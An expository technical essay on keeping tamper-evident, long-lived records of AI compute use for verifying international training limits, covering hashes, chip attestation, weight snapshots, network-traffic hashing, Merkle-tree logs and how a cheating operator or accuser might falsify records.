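# Chain of Custody and Long-Term Integrity of Digital Records of AI Compute Use

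## Records of AI compute use and what must be proved about them

Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence, when they held it, and what they did to it. Courts ask for it with evidence such as blood samples and seized hard drives. An agreement limiting how much computing a company or state may use to train AI models would create the same need, because much of the evidence would be digital records, most of them produced by the party under suspicion. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, observe that governance frameworks increasingly single out models by their total training compute, while enforcement still relies on self-reporting. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audit trails that are hard to falsify among four ways to improve on this. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues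 (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies they survey.

Suppose a data centre with 100,000 AI chips starts keeping records under such an agreement in 2026, and each chip produces one record a minute. The site then produces 144 million records a day, or about 52.6 billion a year. At one kilobyte each, a year's records take up about 53 terabytes, which is not much for a site of this size. In 2036 an inspectorate (the body that checks compliance) accuses the operator (the company or state that runs the hardware) of training a model in June 2026 without declaring it. The alleged run used 5,000 of the chips for thirty days, and the operator denies that it happened.

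A run of that size would have been worth hiding. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives the full speed of an Nvidia H100 chip as 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, 5,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in thirty days. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives roughly 10<sup>25</sup> for the most powerful systems of 2024. The run's actual total would be lower than 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, because real runs never keep their chips fully busy. The run would account for 216 million records, or 0.4% of the year's total. By 2036 the chips have probably been scrapped, and the records are most of what remains of the run.

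### Kinds of record

Chip activity logs are records, kept by a chip's firmware, of what the chip did and when. Hashes of model weights are fingerprints of the numbers that make up a model, taken from a chip's memory while it works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that, ideally, the chip would sign these hashes. Attestation reports are signed statements about a chip's identity and the software on it. Network captures record the traffic entering and leaving the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the operator keeps the traffic and the inspectorate receives only hashes of it. A training transcript, as Shavit defines it, contains the training data, the settings (including the random seed) and the intermediate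 copies of the weights, so that someone else could redo parts of the run and compare the results. Declarations are the operator's own account of what its chips were doing. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working paper, June 2026) calls such an account a manifest. A typical entry would claim that the traffic hashed between two given times contained the answer to a particular user request.

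### Hashes, commitments, signatures and attestation

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. Anyone can compute it quickly from the data, but if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the data. Even the smallest change in the data gives an unrecognisably different hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 hexadecimal digits that begin d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added to the sentence, the digits begin ef537f25. The hash of a terabyte of model weights is also 64 digits long. An inspectorate that recorded that hash in 2026 can therefore check in 2036 whether a file is the same one, without having kept a copy.

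This makes a hash usable as a commitment. The operator hands over the hash now, keeps the data, and reveals the data if someone challenges it. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking AI training, assumes that commitments are binding, meaning that the provider cannot change the evidence afterwards without detection. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic publicly made such commitments in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described software flaws that vendors had not yet fixed. They could not publish the details, so they published fifteen hashes of reports and attack programs and promised to release each document once its disclosure period ended. The hash beginning b63304b2, for example, stands for an attack on a virtual machine monitor. They concede in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents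 of the files, which "could be empty".

A commitment that must hold for ten years has to meet two conditions. First, the operator must be unable to prepare two different files with the same hash, because it chooses the data it commits to. This property, called collision resistance, tends to be the first to fail as a hash function ages. Second, the data must be hard to guess. If a record can only read "busy" or "idle", the inspectorate can hash both words and see which one matches. The operator therefore has to add a random number to the record before hashing, and keep that number as carefully as the record itself.

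A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from data with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Suppose chip 48,213 signs a line reading "3 June 2026, 14:07, weights hash 9c41". If someone later changes 14:07 to 14:08, the check fails, and only a holder of the private key can make a new signature that passes. If the check succeeds, the inspectorate knows that some holder of the private key signed exactly this line, but not whether the chip's clock was right or whether the key had stayed inside the chip.

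The inspectorate also needs evidence that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. A certificate chain provides this evidence through a series of signed statements, each certifying the next key, that starts from a key the inspectorate already trusts. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the chain behind a security feature of AMD's server processors. AMD keeps a root key in protected hardware and uses it only to sign one intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key signs a certificate for each processor's own key, which the processor derives from secrets fused into its silicon and from its firmware version. The processor's key signs the attestation report. Anyone checking a 2026 report in 2036 will need every certificate in that chain, so the archive has to hold them too.

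The attestation report in this system is about one kilobyte long and contains a hash of the software at launch, the chip's identifier, the firmware versions and some platform settings, all of it signed. The processor builds the launch hash one memory page at a time, hashing each new page together with the previous result, so changing a single byte or the loading order changes the final value. An inspectorate can send a random number and ask for it to be included in the report's 64 free bytes, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report. But the launch hash doesn't cover anything the machine loads after start-up, so a training program fetched over the network later would leave it unchanged. Asad and colleagues also point out that software with a backdoor gets just as valid a report as clean software, because attestation only establishes which code the machine loaded.

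### Five things to prove

To settle the 2036 dispute on the records, the parties have to establish five separate things.

| Property | What someone must show in 2036 | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Chip 48,213 produced this record | Someone copied the key out of the chip and signed on a laptop |
| Integrity | The record has not changed since it was made | Someone replaced the weight hash in 2031 |
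| Time | The record existed in June 2026 | Someone wrote it in 2035 and dated it 2026 |
| Completeness | The archive covers every chip for every minute | The operator left out 5,000 chips |
| Continuous custody | Named holders account for the records over all ten years | An unnamed contractor held the archive for two years |

Hashes and signatures mainly help prove a record's integrity and origin, but they also reduce what must be proved about custody. If a file from 2026 matches a hash that the inspectorate received in 2026, it hardly matters who held the file in between. Someone must still account for who held the list of hashes, but that list is much smaller than the 53 terabytes of records.

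A record can meet nearly all of these tests and still be false. For example, a month of records from chip 48,213 might all say "climate model" when the chip was training a language model. The signatures would be valid, the hashes would match those the inspectorate received at the time, and the custody papers would have no gaps. No later check of the hash can reveal the falsehood, because it was already in the data when the operator hashed it. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI Workflows* (2026), which sets out a protocol for committing AI workflows to a ledger, acknowledges that the protocol assumes, but does not enforce, that the identifier in a record describes the run it names. Without that assumption, a recorder could enter one run under two descriptions.

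Catching such a record requires evidence from outside it. Shavit proposes having the firmware copy the weights at random moments, then testing whether the training transcript leads to those weights. The timing must be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand. Only a sample of records needs to be checked. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 0.1% of records false, 3,200 challenges give a 96% chance. In the running example, where the operator would have had to mislabel 0.4% of the year's 52.6 billion records, about 800 challenges would give the same chance. These figures assume that the operator still has the underlying data and that each challenge reliably distinguishes a false record from a true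 one.

The formula also assumes that the archive contains false records. If the operator declared 95,000 chips and ran the other 5,000 unrecorded, every record in the archive may be true, signed and in the right order, and random challenges will never find anything. Only an independent count can expose the omission. Shavit therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards, but admits that some would have to be exempt, so his guarantee covers only the chips the operator lets the inspectorate monitor. Baker and colleagues separate the task of accounting for all computing in known data centres from that of ruling out hidden ones. As a rough cross-check, Wasil and colleagues think an inspectorate could estimate the operations performed at a site from its energy use, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. The missing chips here are 5% of the site for one month, which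 a crude estimate could easily miss.

Dating and storing the records cause more ordinary problems. Shavit's scheme is meant to catch a run from the past few months, while inspectors can still examine the chips. In Cankaya's design, the devices on the network cables send no timestamps, because timestamps could be used to leak information. Each side instead records when the hashes arrive, so the date of a record checked in 2036 would depend on logs kept by two opponents. The proposals leave storage to the operator. Cankaya's design assumes that the operator keeps everything that went into a hash for as long as the agreement requires, and *OVIG* depends on the provider keeping its evidence available.

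### Denial by the operator and fabrication by the accuser

To falsify the records of June 2026, an outside intruder would have to break in, alter the archive and leave undetected while the operator's security staff tried to stop him. The operator writes and stores the records and may hold the signing keys, so it can make a false record at the start instead of altering a true one later. Commercial security features are not designed for an adversary in this position. The AMD feature that Asad and colleagues describe treats the host's software as hostile, but it trusts whoever physically houses the machine not to carry out invasive attacks on the chip. In a compliance dispute, the party housing the machine is the one accused. Researchers have also extracted the root secret of first-generation chips without physical tools, by chaining firmware flaws, which is enough to forge attestation reports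 on the affected chips. Cankaya assumes for the worst case that a government and all its domestic companies act together, and Shavit considers a chipmaker that helps by building a backdoor into the logging firmware.

The operator's one weakness is that it wants to look innocent. Shavit and Cankaya both model it as a "covert adversary", a cryptographic term for a party that cheats only if it can still appear honest. The inspectorate therefore needs to catch it only once. Stonewalling does little to help the operator, because Shavit would count a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, and under Cankaya's protocol an operator that cannot produce the data behind a hash fails the challenge.

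That last rule looks hard to apply to a ten-year-old archive, because honest data centres lose disks too. Cankaya acknowledges that a failed match does not show whether a stray bit flip or a cheat caused it. An operator has less to fear from a failed match if it can blame a malfunction, but treating every malfunction as a breach will soon wreck the agreement. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure of escalating disclosure that ends in a finding of error or malice, but he leaves the details open.

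The accuser may also cheat. In 2036 a rival state could produce a record dated June 2026, with the weight hash of a forbidden model and a valid signature from chip 48,213. If someone had extracted that chip's key in the meantime, the signature would be identical to a genuine one. A quantum computer that could derive private keys from public ones would allow the same forgery without access to the chip. A dishonest inspectorate could also alter its own list of hashes so that the operator's genuine files failed every challenge. Cankaya plans for an inspectorate that wants to steal model weights and code, but gives little attention to one that wants to frame the operator. His design still offers some protection, because an optical splitter sends identical hashes to both sides and both store them. If the two lists differed ten years later, an outsider would know that at least one was wrong, but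 to tell which, he would need a copy from a third party or signatures made with a key that neither side could have obtained.

A guilty operator confronted with a genuine record of the run can also claim that someone stole the signing key and forged the record. The signature can't disprove this, because a thief's signature would look the same. The inspectorate would have to show that the record existed before anyone could have taken the key.

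## Proposed designs for recording AI compute use

The inspectorate can show in 2036 that a record is older than any theft of a key only if it received something from the operator in 2026. Researchers have described several ways to arrange this, most of which exist only as designs. Cankaya calls his design a working draft and published it partly so that engineers and policy experts would point out its mistakes. A design paper can show that a scheme's steps fit together and that each party has a reason to accept the result, but not how often the equipment would fail or what weaknesses a well-funded attacker would find in it.

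### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit starts from the fact that a large model does not fit on one chip. During training, each chip holds a part of the weights, called a shard. A shard consists of millions or billions of numbers that change with every training step. Their values at any moment depend on everything that went into the run up to then. Nobody would arrive at the same numbers by accident, so a copy of the shard can serve as a fingerprint of the run.

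The chip's firmware interrupts work at random moments, copies the shard to operator-controlled storage, and computes the shard's hash. In Shavit's example calculation, this happens to each chip once every ten days on average. The firmware can write the hash to on-chip memory that only it can write to, which suits a site with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash with its private key and send it to a server that the inspectorate trusts. The chip then waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work, so an operator that blocked the message would also stop the chip.

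All this fails if the operator can run firmware that doesn't log. Chipmakers would have to sign only firmware that logs, and the chips would have to reject unsigned firmware and older signed versions. An operator might still run the old version all year and update it the day before an inspection, so Shavit suggests that chips attest at an earlier date that they have been updated.

Meanwhile, the operator saves the training transcript and periodically sends the inspectorate the snapshot hashes and hashes of the transcripts that explain them. The inspectorate then picks chips at random and examines them at the data centre or a neutral site. An inspector checks that each chip's serial number matches the one requested, reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering.

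The number of chips to inspect depends on how likely a randomly chosen chip is to hold a snapshot of the run. If a run uses a fraction *u* of the operator's chips for *T* days, and each chip takes *f* snapshots a day, that probability is *u*(1 − e<sup>−*fT*</sup>). For the disputed run of June 2026, with 5% of the chips, thirty days and 0.1 snapshots a day, the probability is 4.75%, so inspecting 48 chips afterwards would give a 90% chance of finding at least one snapshot. If the agreement allowed runs of up to half this size, the number would rise to 59, because the operator could legally have stopped after fifteen days and snapshots from before then would not prove a violation. Shavit's table gives 771 inspections a year for an operator with 100,000 chips and a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and 24,300 for a run the size of GPT-3, which took about a thirtieth as much computing.

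A snapshot proves only that the chip held certain numbers. To find out what produced them, the two sides use a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both trust, with no outside connection. The inspectorate supplies the hashes and the operator supplies the data. After confirming that the data matches the hashes, the cluster loads one of the saved intermediate copies of the weights, repeats the training steps that follow it, and compares the result with the logged shard. Hardware noise makes two runs of the same program give slightly different results, so the cluster accepts any result within a small agreed distance of the shard. The operator must keep the snapshot itself for this comparison, because comparing hashes can't distinguish a near match from a complete mismatch. The cluster reports only whether the operator passed or failed.

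The method comes from Proof-of-Learning, a technique for proving who trained a model, and it is the weakest part of the scheme. Researchers have already found ways to fool Proof-of-Learning, and Shavit's problem is harder because the operator has the original transcript, which someone falsely claiming to have trained another company's model would lack. The operator can alter that transcript to hide a violation, and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than the run itself took. Shavit defines what a good test would have to achieve but leaves the search for one to others. Checking a transcript must take little compute, and producing a false one that reliably passes must take at least some large amount.

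He does suggest one way to make forgery harder. Before training begins, the operator hashes the training settings and data, and the chip logs that hash. Because this fixes the data before the chip takes any snapshots of the run, the operator can't invent data later to fit them. But the method doesn't extend easily to online reinforcement learning, which generates much of its data during the run.

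In a dispute in 2036, the date the inspectorate received the transcript's hashes matters as much as the test. Computing tends to get cheaper, so a forgery that was unaffordable in 2026 may be affordable ten years later. If the inspectorate has held the hashes since 2026, the later drop in price does not help the operator forge the transcript.

### What others have built or changed since 2023

Several components of such a system now exist in some form. One is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets a chip run an agreed program on secret data and sign the result. Baker and colleagues name NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the companies that have introduced or announced versions of it. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions.

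Work on repeating a computation exactly has also progressed. Cankaya reports reproducing the rounding behaviour of Qwen3 4B, a small language model, by simulating the order in which the original hardware added its numbers. If this works in general, an inspectorate would no longer need to tolerate small differences, which an operator could use to hide information. The operator would have to avoid arithmetic whose order varies by chance, and to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. The inspectorate could then repeat a 2026 computation in 2036 without 2026 chips. However, Cankaya demonstrated this only for inference, the use of a finished model, and he describes his simulator as a proof of concept that he has not made efficient.

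A zero-knowledge proof might remove the need for a trusted cluster, because it lets the operator prove a statement about its data without showing the data to any other machine. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). That may be fast enough to check a sample, but zkLLM works with whole numbers and does not reproduce the rounding of the original run.

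None of these projects is the snapshot firmware that Shavit described. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart estimated that verification by rerunning parts of a declared workload still needed one to five years of development.

### Hashing the traffic on the network cables

Cankaya proposes monitoring network cables and leaving the AI chips unmodified. He wants a system that can be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The operator first divides its servers into closed groups. A group that only does inference might contain a few hundred AI chips. Each group can communicate with the outside only through cables fitted with network taps, devices that copy passing traffic. Recording then takes five steps.

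1. A user's request enters over the cable and the answer leaves the same way, mixed with file transfers, administrators' sessions and other users' traffic.
2. The tap hashes this traffic in groups of packets. It has fixed circuits and runs no software that anyone could hack, and it doesn't know where one file ends and the next begins.
3. A gateway under the operator's control receives the hashes and sends them on as fresh light pulses with altered timing, so that the tap can't smuggle secrets out in the form of its signal. An optical splitter returns a copy to the inspectorate's device, which checks that the gateway changed nothing.
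4. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent only hashes.
5. The operator keeps the traffic itself, which Cankaya calls the plaintext, or whatever it needs to reproduce it. It also writes the manifest that says what the traffic was.

Only the hashes leave the site. At any later time, the inspectorate can choose some of them at random and demand to know what data they represent. It sends its choice over a one-way link to an evaluation environment inside the operator's data centre. This environment is otherwise cut off from the outside and contains at least three small computer clusters with different hardware and software. The operator, the inspectorate and a third party each trust a different cluster.

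The operator feeds the plaintext, the manifest entries and the technical settings into all three clusters. Each cluster checks the plaintext against the hashes, reassembles the files and repeats the declared computation. It can use ordinary, untrusted AI chips for the heavy work, because the small trusted computer controlling them doesn't give them the declared answer, which they would need to fake a match. Each cluster then checks whether the work followed the rules, for example by confirming that the model was on an approved list. A result leaves the environment only if all the clusters agree on it. If they find nothing wrong, the result may contain only the challenged hashes.

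A challenge can also end early. If the plaintext is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator fails outright. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the parties have to investigate. If the clusters disagree, no result is released and the parties also investigate. A dishonest inspectorate could make its cluster disagree on purpose, since it can learn one bit about the secret data from each stoppage. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

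The main advantage of this design for old records is that evidence can be judged long after it is collected. An inspectorate could examine traffic from 2026 with software written in 2036, so an operator trying to disguise a forbidden run would have to defeat tests that did not exist yet.

The disputed run, however, was a training run, and the design handles training less well than inference. Its 5,000 chips would exchange most of their data over internal links much faster than the cables to the outside. To cover these links, the inspectorate would need either one boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the links themselves. Those taps could probably capture only random samples, and engineers are still studying whether simple splitters work at such speeds. An operator might also send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such leaks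 below a few kilobits a second, but not to stop them. One kilobit a second adds up to about 324 megabytes in thirty days, far less than the weights of a large model.

Some of the recording equipment is also not yet available. Researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, but they used a programmable switch. Nobody has yet built the fixed-circuit version that Cankaya wants. He knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic the way his taps would.

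### Registries, declarations and the missing hours

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims: the declared uses took place as declared, they complied with the rules, the known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and there were no hidden data centres. An operator needs to defeat the checks on only one of these claims, so the weakest check largely determines how secure the system is.

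Their system relies on the operator's confidential declarations, which would include model weights, training data, data from the model's use, training code and, where a test requires it, intermediate results or figures on how busy the hardware was. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar registry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre would keep the full training transcript of each run, encrypted except when a mutually trusted data centre needs it for a check. They think operators could set this up in less than a year, but would prefer that the chips also report their own activity.

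With a registry in place, the inspectorate can do what both groups call compute accounting, which means adding up the uses it has confirmed and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart point out that training programs often compute the same intermediate results twice to save memory, so a run declared at 10<sup>25</sup> operations may have taken 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An operator could claim such repetition to hide other work. At full speed, the 100,000 chips in the running example could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in thirty days. If the accounts were uncertain by a tenth of that, the uncertainty would be large enough to hide two runs the size of the disputed one.

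Baker and colleagues would also use sources outside the archive, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They are unsure how well these would work, since that depends on how many people knew and how loyal they are. Still, people who worked at the site in 2026 might remember in 2036 that 5,000 chips were missing from the accounts.

### Keys inside chips or guarded devices outside them

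The designers disagree mainly over how much an inspectorate should rely on secret keys inside AI chips. Such keys need little extra equipment because each chip an operator adds can produce its own signatures, and each signature identifies the chip it came from. Baker and colleagues add that features inside the chip offer the fullest view of what it is doing. Their version requires secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and a private key that the operator can't read or overwrite without leaving traces. If the inspectorate distrusts the manufacturer, it could perhaps approve the software itself.

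In Cankaya's design, each of two rival states trusts only its own devices, and the devices check one another. Both states need to inspect only parts without digital logic, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which they can examine under a microscope. Cankaya thinks the field should give very low priority to building processors that both states can trust. He cites an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor by changing only the distribution of chemical impurities in the silicon, which even an electron microscope would hardly reveal. He also argues that thirty years of work on nuclear treaties produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple circuits.

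The two positions overlap in practice. Shavit concedes that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation, so his design has inspectors look for physical damage. Cankaya's taps use keys to sign their hashes, but his system does not rely on keys or seals alone. Scher and Thiergart favour a compromise in which a separate secure processor sits beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Both states would still have to trust that processor, but Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could develop one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

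One drawback of Cankaya's plan is that someone must continuously watch the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters, while sensors detect radio signals and sound. Another is that a tap's hash is tied to a cable rather than a chip. So to show in 2036 that chip 48,213 was behind a particular cable in June 2026, the inspectorate would need inventories and cabling plans from that time, and a witness or document to authenticate them.

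A leaked key does more damage to an old record than to a recent one. Shavit's inspectors might notice that someone had drilled into a chip, but they might find no sign of a side-channel attack, which works out a key from traces such as the chip's timing. By 2036, the chip behind a 2026 record would probably no longer exist. A hash that both sides have held since 2026 depends on no secret, so a leaked key would not weaken it. If Shavit's chips report to a server, the inspectorate holds such hashes for every snapshot. If they store the hashes internally, it must trust the operator for all but the few chips it inspects. The server version is therefore much better suited to disputes that arise years later, though Shavit presents the choice as depending mainly on whether the site has an outside connection.

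Baker and colleagues treat on-chip features and network taps as separate layers to be used together, so that a forger would have to defeat both. That seems the most sensible position if states can afford it and the same flaw doesn't affect both layers.

### Storage, lost data and age

Neither Shavit nor Cankaya describes how to maintain an archive for ten years.

| Question | Shavit | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|
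| How long must the operator keep the data? | Transcripts until the inspectorate has checked them | Plaintext for as long as needed, with no period given |
| What if honest storage fails? | No rule for lost snapshots or transcripts | Missing plaintext counts as a failed challenge |
| What if the hash function weakens? | A publicly agreed function, with no plan to replace it | No function fixed and no plan to replace it |

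The hashed data would be much harder to store than the hashes themselves. Under Shavit's scheme, 100,000 chips would make about 3.65 million snapshots a year. The snapshots would fill 36.5 petabytes, assuming ten gigabytes each, while their hashes would take up 117 megabytes. In Cankaya's design, a single cable carrying an average of ten gigabits a second would produce 39 petabytes of plaintext a year. Storing only one hash per megabyte would reduce this to about 1.3 terabytes, though Cankaya lets the parties decide how much data each hash covers. For comparison, he notes that the US government's strictest logging tier required civilian agencies to keep complete network traffic for 72 hours, until the government withdrew the rule in May 2026.

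An operator could save space by storing only what it needs to regenerate the traffic. It would then have to preserve the old models, software and settings, and reproduce every byte exactly. Ordinary operating systems don't always divide the same data into packets the same way, so the operator would need special networking software from the start.

The treatment of lost data is a more serious gap. Random challenges detect honest losses as well as cheating, so an operator whose disks had lost 0.1% of the plaintext over ten years would very probably fail at least one of 3,000 challenges. An agreement could require operators to report losses as they occur, before they know which hashes the inspectorate will challenge. For ambiguous findings in general, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification, then moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and partial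 penalties.

Cankaya also leaves open how to stop an operator from discarding hashes before they reach the inspectorate. He suggests that the taps could sign the successive roots of a structure related to the Merkle tree. A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes with a single top value, the root, which changes if any entry below it changes.

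## How append-only logs reveal tampering

An append-only log is a list of records that grows only at its end. Anyone who holds an earlier summary of the list can detect a later deletion or change. The operator keeps the log on its own disks and can still edit it, but can't make the edited log match summaries sent off-site before the edit.

### Hash chains

The simplest summary is the last link of a hash chain. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the formula C<sub>i</sub> = H(C<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ X<sub>i</sub>), where H is the hash function, X<sub>i</sub> is the new record and ‖ means "followed by". Each link is therefore the hash of the previous link and the new record. Three records from chip 48,213 give three links:

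- C<sub>1</sub> = H(X<sub>1</sub>)
- C<sub>2</sub> = H(C<sub>1</sub> ‖ X<sub>2</sub>)
- C<sub>3</sub> = H(C<sub>2</sub> ‖ X<sub>3</sub>)

Suppose the operator later changes X<sub>1</sub> from "14:07, training" to "14:07, idle". This changes C<sub>1</sub>, which is computed from X<sub>1</sub>. C<sub>1</sub> is part of the input to C<sub>2</sub>, so C<sub>2</sub> changes too, although the second record is unchanged, and C<sub>3</sub> changes in turn. An inspectorate that holds only the original C<sub>3</sub> can detect a change to any of the three records. But if C<sub>3</sub> never left the site, the operator can recompute all three links, because computing them requires no secret.

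Proving that a record belongs to a hash chain takes a lot of data, because the operator has to supply a hash for every record between it and the last link. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach put this at 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. For one year of the running example, proving a single record would take an average of 26 billion hashes, or 841 gigabytes.

### Merkle trees

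A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify one for public logs of website certificates. Their document, RFC 9162, is an experimental specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. Eight records give this tree:

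```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h1 is the hash of record 1, h12 is the hash of h1 followed by h2, and so on up to the root. Laurie and colleagues add a byte of value 0 in front of each record and a byte of value 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing. Without these markers, an operator could present h1 followed by h2 as a single record.

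An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. Suppose the inspectorate holds the root and challenges record 3. The operator sends the record and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The inspectorate then does the following.

1. It hashes record 3 to get h3.
2. It hashes h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It hashes h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It hashes h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the root it holds.

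If the operator had altered record 3, it would have to break the hash function to find other hashes that still led to the same root.

The inspectorate also needs to know that the operator has only added records to the end of the log. Suppose it received one root, h1234, when the log had four records and another when it had eight. For a consistency proof, the operator sends one hash, h5678. If the inspectorate hashes its old root with h5678 and gets the new root, the first four records are the same in both versions and in the same order. One hash is enough because the old root is part of the new tree. If the old root covered only three records, the proof would need four hashes: h3, h4, h12 and h5678. The inspectorate would rebuild the old root from h12 and h3, and the new one from all four.

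For a log of *n* records, an inclusion proof takes at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof at most one more, so doubling the log adds one hash to each maximum. With the year's 52.6 billion records, an inclusion proof takes at most 36 hashes, or 1,152 bytes. A log holding ten years of records at that rate would raise the maximum by three hashes.

Crosby and Wallach built a log server around a nearly identical structure, which they call a history tree, and loaded it with 80 million entries by replaying four million real ones twenty times. The server accepted 1,750 entries a second on one core of a 2.4 GHz processor. Signing a new root after each entry took more than four-fifths of that time, so signing one root for many entries would make it faster. The site in the running example would produce 1,667 records a second, so even this prototype would keep up, though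 only narrowly.

The server produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries still in memory, but only 32 a second for entries scattered over the whole log, because it had to find each one on disk. At that rate, the 800 random challenges from the earlier example would take 25 seconds. However, the test log held only 80 million entries, about thirteen hours of the site's output, so the experiment does not show how a log of 52.6 billion would perform.

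Crosby and Wallach also show how to prove that a list of search results is complete. Each record carries a label, such as "training", and each node of the tree carries the combined labels of everything below it. When the inspectorate asks for all training records, the operator may leave out a branch only if the node at its top shows that nothing below has that label. The same method lets the operator delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted only those. In one test, they kept only the entries from one computer, 1.92% of the total, and could discard 95.1% of the tree's nodes.

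Labelling records could make a ten-year archive much smaller, for instance by letting the operator drop idle minutes. But the operator would also drop any training record that someone had labelled "idle" at the start. The parties also have to choose the kinds of label when they set up the log, so an inspectorate can't search in 2036 by a property that nobody thought of in 2026.

### Keys that change after every record

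Researchers have also protected logs with secret keys that change over time. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and protects earlier entries when an attacker captures the machine that keeps the log. The attacker cannot read entries made before the capture, or alter or destroy them unnoticed. The machine starts with a key, K<sub>1</sub>, which a trusted party also holds.

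1. It computes a tag from the record and the current key. Nobody can compute a valid tag without the key.
2. It derives the next key from the current one with a function that nobody can reverse.
3. It erases the current key.

An intruder who breaks in at record 1,000 finds only K<sub>1000</sub>. He can forge records from then on, but he can't work back to K<sub>999</sub>, so he can't rewrite the earlier ones. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The trusted party derives all the keys from K<sub>1</sub> to check the tags.

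The scheme doesn't stop an operator that keeps the first key, K<sub>1</sub>, from rewriting old records. K<sub>1</sub> is only a few dozen bytes long, and the operator can copy it before writing the first record. In 2031 it could change "training" to "climate model" in every record from June 2026, derive the old keys again and compute new tags. An inspectorate checking with its own copy of K<sub>1</sub> would find nothing wrong. The operator can't prove that it erased K<sub>1</sub>, because no test can rule out a hidden copy. In a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey acknowledged that such logs work only if the logging machine is still honest when it writes the records.

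The inspectorate could cheat in the same way, since it also holds K<sub>1</sub>. Kelsey mentions an extension by Jason Holt that uses digital signatures, which would let the inspectorate check records with public keys alone.

Changing keys would be more useful inside a chip whose secrets the operator can't read. Someone who extracted the key of chip 48,213 in 2031 could not use it to sign a record for June 2026, which would weaken a guilty operator's claim that a thief had forged the record. Changing keys would not help against a quantum computer that could derive an old private key from its public key, because the chip can erase only the private key.

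Because nobody knows when a logger turns dishonest, Crosby and Wallach treat it as untrusted from the first entry and rely on outside auditors. This suits a compliance dispute much better than trusting the logger at first.

### Split views and witnesses

An operator could also keep two logs, one recording that 5,000 chips trained a language model in June 2026 and the other that the same chips ran a climate model. Each log is append-only and gives valid inclusion and consistency proofs. If the operator sends the roots of one log to a domestic regulator and the roots of the other to the inspectorate, neither will notice anything wrong. This is called a split view, or equivocation. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that it defeats their checks, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

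The regulator and the inspectorate can expose a split view by comparing the roots they have received. Two different signed roots for the same number of records are proof of cheating that the operator can't easily deny. Laurie and colleagues mention such comparison, called gossip, but leave its design to others. Crosby and Wallach suggest that whoever submits a record should immediately pass the resulting root to auditors, or that the logger should publish its roots where everyone sees the same ones.

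Independent parties called witnesses can make the comparison routinely. Each witness keeps the last root it signed, asks for a consistency proof whenever a new root arrives, and countersigns the new root only if the proof is correct. Witnesses never need to see the records. The agreement can then require that enough witnesses sign a root before it counts.

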